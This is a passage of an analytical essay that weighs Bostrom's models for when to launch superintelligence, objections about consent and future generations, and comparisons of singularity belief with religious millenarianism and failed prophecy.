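Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Until someone builds a highly capable AI system, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have that system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after the system becomes available, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

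In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until it arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months, before falling to 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause after the system arrives is 1.3 years, the combined length of the 70% and 25% periods.

If people could also choose when the system arrives, the best choice in the model would be to skip all five years and still pause for 1.3 years. At the assumed rates, the risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but people would get the benefits five years earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards a capable system and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

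He also considers tests that show how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then for developers to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, with the initial risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by about two years, at slightly higher risk.

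The argument depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives reasons but no measurements. It also requires that someone can pause at the end. He thinks the least troublesome pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that any lead is currently only months long. In the five-year scenario, a developer that hurried and then found it couldn't pause would launch at a risk of 50%, compared with 39% if it had taken the full five years and launched without pausing.

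Government bans could last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways they might go wrong. They could drive the work into secret military programmes or less cooperative countries. If hardware kept improving during a ban, progress after it ended could be dangerously abrupt. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Life extension without superintelligence

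The argument for haste weakens if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now, and safety researchers would have that time to work.

He also calculates what happens if yearly mortality drops to one in 1,400 as soon as a capable system exists. If the initial risk is 50%, the system is available immediately and the later rates of safety progress are the same as in the five-year scenario, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%, the best pause is nearly 15 years. Longer lives similarly favor waiting under the simpler formula from the previous tables. With safety progress of 10% a year, the risk at which people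 should stop waiting would fall from about 19% to about 4% if other medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200.

One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, although he admits that they could push the best launch date back considerably. He leaves them out of his main tables, which amounts to treating their probability as zero. Others asked why he had ignored cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

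In his replies, Bostrom agreed that progress in either preservation or longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline. He thought there was at least a somewhat decent chance that existing preservation methods already work, but he saw formidable social obstacles, since for decades almost nobody had used these methods. Longevity medicine would be easier to spread, but it had advanced slowly. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he took this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

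He offered no numbers, so the objection still partly holds. Longevity research has progressed slowly, which is a reason to doubt that it will succeed soon at its present pace. But that record is weaker evidence of what would happen if governments spent even a fraction as much on ageing research as companies spend on AI, which supporters of delay could propose.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

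To see why, suppose for illustration that the AI makes consumption grow by 8% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the planner switches it off, consumption stays at its current level. The planner should keep it running as long as another year's growth adds more than 1% to welfare, because a 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 1% of welfare.

Suppose first that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Choose units in which a 1% rise in consumption adds 0.01, and let welfare start at 5. Each year of growth adds 0.08, while the risk of extinction initially reduces expected welfare by 0.05, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer they have more to lose, and the expected loss equals the yearly gain when welfare reaches 8. This takes 37.5 years, by which time consumption has grown twentyfold and the total risk of extinction has reached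 about 31%.

Now suppose that each doubling of consumption adds only half as much benefit as the one before. The planner should then switch off the AI after about five years, when consumption has risen by half and the total risk is about 5%. The two planners face the same starting point, technology and danger, and differ only in how much they think a rich society gains by becoming richer.

Jones found that the planner tolerates a much higher total risk if the AI also reduces mortality, because people then gain more years of life as well as more consumption in each year. As Robert Hall and Jones argued in an earlier paper (2007), extra consumption matters less and less as a society gets richer, while an extra year of life remains very valuable.

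Someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should accept much less risk than someone who expects an end to ageing. Bostrom's high risk thresholds apply to the second case. People who already live comfortably in rich countries would have little reason to take such risks for economic growth.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live for 1,400 years

In footnote 21, Bostrom says the probability of doom can also be read as the expected fraction of the world's people who die when superintelligence is launched. A reader responded with the example of a procedure that certainly kills 97% of humanity and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The simple model scores this the same as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Most people would find the procedure horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations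 has a reason to think the gamble is worse, since the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good or bad. He noted that a lottery can give everyone the same chance and still produce extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians care about.

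The first reply doesn't answer the objection, which still applies at the risk of about 20% that the later models often accept. A reader could ask whether it would be right to kill one person in five so that the others could live for centuries. The second reply is more promising, because many people do distinguish killing from letting something happen. But the model doesn't include that distinction, and it is doubtful that a company launching a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone is merely allowing progress to continue. Concern for equal outcomes does favour the gamble, but only because failure would kill everyone.

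The simple formula also ignores how the benefits are distributed. Suppose that only one person in ten received the life-extending treatment and the rest kept their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77% would still be acceptable under the formula, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives with no prospect of living longer.

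### Do people care only about their own lifespans?

Existing people want more than years of good life for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the human race to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. Readers objected that a calculation for existing people should include these wishes.

Bostrom does consider concern for other living people. An old man might prefer a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, who have time to wait, but they might prefer an earlier one for his sake. Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician who writes about existential risk, objects that this still covers only people alive today, whereas he cares about future generations. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced him on AI, but calls the position in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

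In his replies to readers, Bostrom accepted that people may not want the world to end, but thought this belonged in an analysis from the impersonal view. That is odd, because the wish belongs to people who exist now. A person-affecting view would have to include it if it counted people's wishes as well as the length and quality of their lives.

Bostrom also argued that societies care little about people not yet conceived. Governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for current citizens, and leave large debts to those who come later. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This distinction matters because the model gives future generations no weight at all, rather than a low weight.

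A second reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, people who make no such sacrifice would launch after about 9 years under the basic formula, at a risk of 19%. Those who make it could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%, so a fairly modest concern for future generations would cut the risk by about two thirds.

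Häggström expects Bostrom to deflect such criticism by saying that the recommendations follow from the person-affecting view and are not his own. He calls the passage that restricts the analysis a "deniability clause", and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the other for later. In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a better view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different moral theories share the decision. He had worked out the impersonal view in earlier papers, and saw value in doing the same for other positions philosophers take seriously.

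This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, and both the abstract and the conclusion name the person-affecting view. But the sentences there that compare superintelligence to surgery don't mention that view, so a reader who remembers only the analogy may mistake it for a conclusion about what humanity should do.

### Who agrees to the operation?

Häggström argues that launching superintelligence requires humanity's consent, just as surgery requires the patient's. He asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, not from everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a complete ban. He is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent, and doubts that Bostrom would get it. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the question crazy. He cites no survey, so this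 is only a guess, but Bostrom has no evidence either that people would accept the risks in his tables.

Consent matters more because people's interests differ. Under the basic formula, with safety progress of 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should favour launching once the risk falls to about 48%, while someone who expects another 70 years should wait until it is about 11%. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, he thinks the best launch date becomes earlier. But a planner could balance everyone's interests correctly and still lack their consent, just as a patient can refuse an operation even when the doctor is right about the odds.

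The people who decide may also accept more risk than the rest of humanity would. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers it could prevent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. In the model, actors who cared only about their own survival should be willing to gamble more, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a company whose owners would accept a 20% risk might hold back a system with a 30% chance of disaster. If a new safety technique cut that chance to 15%, they would launch the system and expose everyone else to a danger they would otherwise have avoided, at least for a time.

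A defender of early launch could answer that delay also lacks consent. Nobody asked the 170,000 people who die each day whether they wanted to take the chance, and a majority that votes to wait imposes its choice on a dying minority. But if both choices must be justified to the people they harm, that is a reason to ask those people, and it gives the head of an AI company no authority to choose for them.

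## The view that this is millenarian belief in secular form

People who want to hurry towards superintelligence and people who want to wait both expect a single transition that could end disease, poverty and ageing, or end humanity. Scholars of religion find this expectation similar to millennialism and apocalypticism. Millennialism is the belief that a total transformation of the world is coming and will end the old evils. Apocalypticism is the belief that the present order will soon end in a decisive event that reveals or brings in a new one. Several scholars argue that belief in the singularity belongs to this tradition, with evolution or computing power in the place of God.

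If these critics are right, some people may find the singularity convincing because it resembles a story they already know. Their conviction would then be weaker evidence that the singularity will happen.

### Geraci's three marks

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci worked out the comparison in detail. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he gave three marks of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) finds the same marks in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. Its ancient sources include the Book of Revelation and the letters of Paul.

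Ancient believers felt alienated because evil powers made good people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil see the body as the problem, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. Geraci sees a sharp dualism here, in which the mind has all the value and the body holds it back.

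A universe full of computation is the counterpart of the heavenly new world, a kingdom that God would purify of all evil. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that "dumb" matter would turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". In *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected machines to spread through space and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought".

Believers would receive glorified, angelic bodies to live in God's kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil expect uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a machine. An uploaded mind might use a robot at first, but Kurzweil wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both also expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them. They believe a person is a neural pattern, so a replica would be as good as the original.

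The two stories also share a sequence of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys the Earth and creates the New Jerusalem. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, see the influence of this sequence in the belief that technology will first make a paradise on Earth and then end biological life. Moravec, for example, thought that before mind uploading began, robots would give people a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden.

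Some of the religious themes Geraci finds are explicit in the books. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. But Geraci chose the authors who best fit his argument, and he notes exceptions even among writers on robots, such as Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

The marks fit Bostrom's argument for caution less well. One of his estimates of what is at stake counts only biological humans on ordinary planets, so it doesn't depend on people gaining purified bodies. More importantly, ancient believers thought God had already decided how history would end, and Geraci finds the same sense of inevitability in Moravec and Kurzweil. The dominance claim requires the outcome to be open, because nobody would have a reason to work on safety if it were fixed. Bostrom's 2026 case for haste fits the marks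 better, because the high levels of risk it would justify depend on a cure for ageing.

### Hughes's types and the four errors

James Hughes made a similar comparison from inside the movement, as a director of the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists believe people can use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. His *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), sorts millennial beliefs by the role humans play in bringing about the perfect world.

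| Type | What brings about the perfect world | Religious example | Secular example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premillennialism | An outside power, after a terrible period that people cannot prevent | Christians who await the Rapture, when God rescues the righteous | Marxists who expect the impersonal workings of capitalism to bring on revolution |
| Amillennialism | A movement or institution that is already at work | The early Church's official doctrine | Communists abroad who saw Stalin's regime as a paradise |
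| Postmillennialism | Human achievements, which have to come first | Christian campaigners against slavery and alcohol | Leninists who thought a revolutionary vanguard had to lead the workers |

Hughes describes four errors that millennialists of any type can make. Two concern the outcome: utopian optimism, which leads people to underestimate risk, and apocalyptic pessimism, which leads them to overestimate it. The other two concern human influence. Fatalists think nothing anyone does can change the outcome, while messianists think a particular person, group or project has a unique role in securing it. The same person can make an error about the outcome and another about human influence.

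Kurzweil combines optimism with fatalism. Hughes finds him uniformly enthusiastic, even though Kurzweil acknowledges that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. Kurzweil insists that the trends he plots have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Critics reply that he leaves out technologies whose progress stalled because of design problems or slow adoption.

Moravec warned that an entity that "fails to keep up with its neighbors is likely to be eaten", and thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth. Hughes reads this as damnation for late adopters and paradise for an elect.

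Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is Hughes's main example of the pessimist. In a magazine essay in 2000, Joy argued that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology were dangerous in a new way because their products could copy themselves, and he called for a voluntary worldwide halt. Yet he and Kurzweil agreed about which technologies were coming and when. In 2005 they jointly condemned scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they saw as a recipe for a weapon. By 2006, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against that strain. People who consider only catastrophe can easily overlook this benefit, though it does not show that publication was safe.

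Hughes does not call any singularity writer a messianist. The young Yudkowsky, as Goertzel remembers him, would fit the term, because he hoped to solve the problem himself before anyone built an unfriendly machine. An AI company would also fit if it thought it had to build superintelligence first because nobody else could do so responsibly.

The three types are harder to apply than the four errors. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, a reference article, suggests that the optimistic view of AI could be a form of postmillennialism, since people create the golden age through their own work. Hughes stresses that most Singularitarians think technology advances regardless of what people do, which is closer to premillennialism. Kurzweil fits both descriptions, because he thinks people will build the new world and that nothing will stop them. Asking whether he underestimates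 the ways progress could stall is more useful than choosing between the two labels, because the history of technology offers evidence on that question.

Hughes argues that all four errors lead people to undervalue politics. An optimist thinks regulation is unnecessary, a fatalist thinks it is futile, and a messianist wants support for his own mission rather than for a policy. The warning is reasonable, but many people who worry about superintelligence campaign for laws and treaties.

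### A scenario that crowded out the others

A person can make these errors while giving a moderate probability. Michael Wulfsohn describes how this happened to him in *The tyranny of the god scenario* (Wulfsohn, 2018), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. His "god scenario" was the sudden arrival, within a few decades, of a superintelligent machine with complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability at "certainly much less than 50%", but it still dominated his thinking.

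He knew of other possibilities. People might keep direct control of a superintelligent machine, human-level AI might take hundreds of years, or machines might progress slowly beyond human level. These felt much less real to him, and he did not want them to be true. The god scenario terrified him at first, but also excited him. When he watched a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection, he thought of how powerless human intellects might one day be.

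He says the idea appealed to him partly because he liked science fiction and placed a high value on intelligence. He had learned about the subject from an engaging blog post, and his profession had made him used to worrying about unlikely but serious threats. He was also influenced by the fact that famous people such as Stephen Hawking were concerned. None of these influences has much to do with whether the scenario is likely.

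Proponents of the dominance claim can reply that an unlikely event may deserve most of someone's attention if enough depends on it. That would justify thinking a great deal about superintelligence, but not neglecting the other ways it might arrive, because the same expected value calculation has to include them. If sudden arrival has a probability of 20%, the other 80% of cases call for different preparation, some of which might be easier to get right.

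Research freed Wulfsohn from the preoccupation. Analysing AI safety as a global public good made him work through other scenarios in concrete detail until they seemed more real. He also talked with colleagues and read more sceptical accounts, including some whose arguments he rejected. He still thinks the god scenario is a real possibility that people should prepare for.

He suspects that many others in AI safety have felt the same pull, but says he has no basis for concluding that it has distorted decisions among effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. His account is a single case, reported from memory, but it shows that the probability someone gives for an outcome can be a poor guide to how much he thinks about it.

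### The Antichrist in Silicon Valley

Religious language has recently become explicit in the technology industry. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in autumn 2025. He argued that people who propose limits on technology could destroy the United States and bring about a global totalitarian state, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which relied on the Washington Post's account of recordings.

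Thiel thinks the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" (quoted in Reason, 2025). He counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and claims they want a world government to stop science. He bases part of this on a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians that warns about people who proclaim "peace and safety". He takes that phrase to be the Antichrist's slogan, according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*.

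Thiel's lectures also discuss the katechon, a force in the New Testament that restrains the Antichrist for a time, and he identifies it with America. As The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* recounts, he admits that anything strong enough to hold back the Antichrist might also be strong enough to become him, which makes America the natural candidate for both roles. Anyone who wants a powerful institution to protect the world from superintelligence faces the same difficulty.

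Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026. The National Catholic Reporter noted that the Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied any official involvement. In July he published an essay on the subject in the religious journal *First Things*, drawing on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist wins people over by promising peace. Fortune (2026) describes Thiel's version as a figure who makes Christianity comfortable within a technocratic order that promises to manage civilisation's dangers. In lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October, Thiel reportedly accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using worries about AI to make themselves more popular. Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon* reported the accusation, based on recordings that Politico obtained.

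Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces an essay in which Thiel says he took up the Antichrist mainly because nobody else talks about him. David Gibson, who directs Fordham University's Center on Religion and Culture, disagrees. RELEVANT reports that he thinks the end times may be the central impulse of American Christianity, and that Thiel's outlook is fairly standard for an American evangelical.

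Thiel's lectures are weak evidence that belief in a good singularity is disguised religion. He is openly Christian, and in the reported passages he directs his apocalyptic language against people who fear superintelligence rather than presenting a machine as the saviour. The lectures are better evidence for another of Hughes's warnings, that millennialists tend to divide everyone into friends and enemies of the coming order. That habit makes it hard to describe opponents accurately. Bostrom, for instance, partly shares Thiel's fears of permanent technological stagnation and oppressive governments.

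### What the resemblance proves

A belief can have religious origins and still be true. Hughes gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when apocalyptic anxiety was "entirely warranted". The danger of nuclear war was real even when people described it in the language of Revelation.

A story's appeal can still make belief in it weaker evidence that it is true. Suppose that a thoughtful person would believe in a coming singularity 80% of the time if one were coming, and 20% of the time if not. Someone who put the chance of a singularity at 50% should raise it to 80% on learning that she believes in one. But if the story were so attractive that she would believe it 70% of the time even with no singularity coming, they should raise it only to about 53%. In either case, they could ignore her opinion and examine her reasons. Chalmers's argument, for example, depends on whether gains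 in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design machines, a question that religious history cannot settle.

Geraci claims that pervasive Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs in Western culture produced the belief in transcendent machines and uploading, but he does not claim to have refuted the forecasts. He thinks these ideas influence public debate and research funding whether or not the forecasts are accurate, so people should be able to see and discuss the religious part.

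Geraci's main comparison is with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas allow manufactured objects to be sacred. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci connects these traditions with the way Japanese people welcome robots into public life without planning to leave the body behind. The contrast is suggestive, but two cultures can differ in their attitudes to robots for many other reasons.

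The wish for a longer life in a better world is also much older and more widespread than Christianity. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), Hughes finds it in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero searches for immortality, and in a Buddhist text that foretells a kingdom without war where people live for 80,000 years. People everywhere dislike death and injustice, so similar hopes could arise without one culture passing them to another. In *The Death Wish of Humanity* (2010), Vox argues that scientific apocalypticism in the United States developed alongside the most popular Protestant form. She says both began to take shape in the late nineteenth century and came to focus on nuclear war and environmental destruction after the Second World War.

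Syed Mustafa Ali objects to Geraci's approach for a different reason. In an essay whose title links "White Crisis" with "existential risk", he argues that Geraci's focus on religion misses the history of race and colonialism. Ali sees talk of existential risk as part of a strategy, though perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance when other people challenge it. Geraci accepted this limitation, and he and Robinson call the critique powerful. It raises a good question about whose survival and future people have in mind when they speak for humanity. But like Geraci's account, it explains why some people hold the belief, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would be just as dangerous whatever had led people to worry about it.

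In Hughes's experience, most Singularitarians angrily reject the religious comparison. He quotes a list of differences from the Rapture that someone, presumably a Singularitarian, had added to Wikipedia. According to the list, people would cause the singularity, its nature would depend on what they did, the outcome was uncertain, and the belief rested on evidence. The list also included the claim that insiders would have no privilege, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec's warning to those who fail to keep up. The other points hold for only some authors. Chalmers treats the outcome as uncertain, while Kurzweil, as Geraci describes him, regards it as inevitable.

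Some religious believers accept the comparison. Lincoln Cannon, in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), applies Hughes's four warnings to his fellow Mormons. He thinks too many of them treat scripture's darker prophecies as inevitable, although there is precedent for reading them as warnings to act on. A prophecy read as a warning is much closer to the argument for AI safety than one read as inevitable, so uncertainty about the outcome does not by itself distinguish a secular forecast from a religious one.

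Hughes wants people to use the comparison to correct their own biases. He believes that millennial hopes and fears can push slow institutions into useful action, but can also misdirect them. For example, he thinks fear of bioterrorism, together with political and industry pressure, drew American public health spending away from more likely dangers such as pandemic influenza. A believer who takes his advice would check whether she has ignored evidence that progress might stall, and a sceptic would check whether a dislike of doomsday talk has biased his estimate of the risk.

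### When believers build what they foretell

Many people who expect superintelligence are trying to build it, much as postmillennialists have always tried to bring about the world they expected. Both differ from people who expect the Rapture, who can only prepare for it. Hughes finds that utopian movements did best when they pursued worldly goals by human means, and failed disastrously when they relied on supernatural methods, as the Sioux did in the Ghost Dance. AI developers use methods that outsiders can inspect. For example, if a company claims that its machine will soon do research, other people can test the machine on a research problem.

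Predictions about superintelligence are also harder to judge because people are trying to build it. If investors believe that it is ten years away and fund an enormous effort to build it, their belief may help make the date correct. A developer's announced date is partly a plan and may also help raise money. None of this makes the forecast false, but a company that meets its own target has not shown that it understands AI progress in general.

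A warning that prevents a disaster can look like a failed prophecy. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software that stored years as two digits would treat 2000 as 1900 and stop working. Some people bought generators, guns and food. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many analysts believe the repairs prevented serious failures, although the size and cost of the effort remain controversial. If developers take expensive precautions and superintelligence turns out to be harmless, people will likewise dispute whether the precautions were necessary.

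### When the date passes

Critics of apocalyptic movements often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 a woman named Dorothy Martin predicted a great flood and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. The psychologists joined her group undercover to test the hypothesis that when events clearly refute a strong conviction, believers try harder to win converts instead of admitting they were wrong. The book reported that Martin's followers did this. It became the basis for the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with experience.

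*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) contradicts this account. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, found that Martin recanted and that her group dissolved and stopped seeking converts. Part of his evidence comes from Festinger's papers, which the University of Michigan opened to researchers in early 2025. Bunk reports that Kelly also found signs of unethical manipulation by the psychologists and the observers they hired. Riecken, who was undercover, quickly gained high status in the group, whose members called him "Brother Henry", so the group is a poor test of what believers do when left to themselves.

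Kelly's findings undermine the most famous case, but they do not show that failed prophecies always end a movement. Hughes points out that the Seventh-day Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses, both of which drew on nineteenth-century attempts to date the Second Coming, still flourish even though the predictions failed. Since some groups survive a missed date and others do not, critics have no good reason to assume that a failed prediction strengthens belief in it.

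Interest in the singularity has grown even though several early authors' dates for it or its forerunners have passed. Cognitive dissonance might explain some of this, but computers have also become far more capable since those authors wrote, which would make a neutral observer take the idea more seriously too. William Miller's followers had no partly working version of the Second Coming to examine while they waited. Yudkowsky's rejection of his own 1996 article is closer to what Martin did than to what Festinger expected, although he continued to believe superintelligence was important.

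### Telling a forecast from a prophecy

To help distinguish a forecast from a prophecy, a forecaster should state a probability, what evidence would change it, and what would count as being wrong. Stating a probability is not enough on its own, since Yudkowsky's dedication in 1998 did not depend on his estimate, and Wulfsohn's low probability did not guide his attention.

A single missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a modest probability. If Good gave an ultraintelligent machine a 60% chance of arriving in the twentieth century, he also gave a 40% chance that it would not. Judging forecasters requires many of their forecasts, preferably about events a year or two away. When an event is supposed to happen only once, people can instead judge forecasts of the steps that lead up to it.

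Kurzweil does well on one of these checks because he commits himself to dates, with human-level AI by 2030 and the singularity in 2045, and bases them on trends that other people can measure. If 2030 passes without human-level AI, his prediction will have been wrong. He does less well on revision, because he expects his trends to continue partly on the grounds that they have persisted through wars and depressions. A temporary slowdown would therefore give him little reason to change the dates. To treat the dates as forecasts, he would have to say how long a trend could falter before he revised them.

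Chalmers gives a probability, but his proviso about defeaters makes his argument harder to refute, because a defender could blame almost any delay on a lack of interest. People can prevent this only by agreeing beforehand on what would count as a defeater.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom Hughes's chapter mentions, noticed another warning sign: most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's expected lifetime. People who hope to escape death have a motive to believe that the chance will come in time for them. Chalmers's date does not fit this pattern, since he was already a well-known philosopher in 2010 and could hardly expect to be alive in 2100. The pattern is a reason to re-examine convenient dates, though they can still be right.

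Forecasting organisations routinely revise their predictions. Users of the website Metaculus give probabilities on questions that have written rules for settling them, and can change their answers as news arrives. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, publishes updates to its timelines. Revision alone does not distinguish forecasting from millenarian belief, because sects have also recalculated the end of the world after it failed to arrive. The revision has to follow from evidence that the forecasters could have named in advance, and opposite evidence has to be able to move the date the other way. If quick progress always brings the date closer but slow progress never pushes it back, the forecasters are protecting a belief.

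These checks apply much more to the forecast of a singularity than to the dominance claim, which needs no confident forecast. Even a careful forecaster can hold a priority that hardly any forecast would change. If she lowered her probability of a good singularity in this century from 50% to 0.05%, the expected value would fall only by a factor of a thousand. With Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, she would still rank a safe transition above everything else, provided she thought her actions could affect it at all.

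## The objection that the promise makes present costs easy to dismiss

Someone who would put a safe superintelligence first at almost any probability of success would also accept almost any harm in reaching it. Critics see this as a fault in the reasoning. People who expect superintelligence to solve every problem can treat the pollution, lost jobs or public debt they cause along the way as temporary.

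### An argument that would excuse any cost

The critics' argument has six steps.

1. Assume that superintelligence would solve any problem or make it cease to matter.
2. It would then also solve the problems people cause while building it.
3. The costs of building it are therefore temporary, while the benefits are vast and lasting.
4. So no finite cost that people pay now can count against building it.
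5. But some costs would clearly be too high.
6. Reasoning from this assumption therefore cannot tell good trade-offs from bad ones.

Philosophers say that an argument of this kind proves too much. A particular harm may be justified, but the promise of superintelligence is no evidence of this if it would justify every other harm equally well. In the same way, nobody can use a smoke alarm that never stops ringing to find out whether there is a fire.

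One way to check whether people have weighed a harm is to ask whether their reasoning would change if the harm were larger. Suppose a company's managers defend the emissions from a new data centre by saying that AI will one day provide clean energy. If they would give the same defence for ten times the emissions, the amount played no part in their decision.

A defender can reject the third step, because some costs are permanent. Someone who dies from polluted air before superintelligence arrives gains nothing from its cures, though Moravec and Kurzweil, who expect future minds to resurrect the dead, might dispute this. A defender can also take probability into account. If superintelligence has a one in ten chance of solving the problem, the cost must be less than a tenth of the benefit. This limits the costs a defender can accept if someone estimates the benefit and it is not too large. With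 Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, the limit is too high to rule out any ordinary cost. Whether such a large benefit should decide the matter is a separate question.

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), criticises Elon Musk's AI company for releasing 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other air pollutants in Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black part of Memphis. Even someone certain that AI will cure cancer cannot use the cure to excuse this pollution, unless preventing it would delay the cure or make it less likely. If pollution controls would have delayed the company by a month, the choice is between cleaner air and avoiding that delay.

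### Who pays and who profits

Critics add that the harms are already visible, while the benefits are conjecture. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. He also describes content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, points to Amazon's plan for a data centre in Texas with its own gas plant, whose 35 turbines would generate 7.65 gigawatts.

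This contrast is less decisive than it looks, partly because Amazon's plant is still only planned, so its emissions are also a forecast. Climate policy asks people to make sacrifices now to avoid harm that scientists predict, and most of these critics support it. A predicted benefit can deserve as much weight as an observed harm when the evidence for it is good. But physicists have measured how carbon dioxide traps heat, and nobody has observed a superintelligence, so its benefits need a much larger discount for uncertainty.

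Many people who make the promise also stand to profit from it. They may still be right, but their confidence alone is weak evidence, and other people should ask for reasons they can check.

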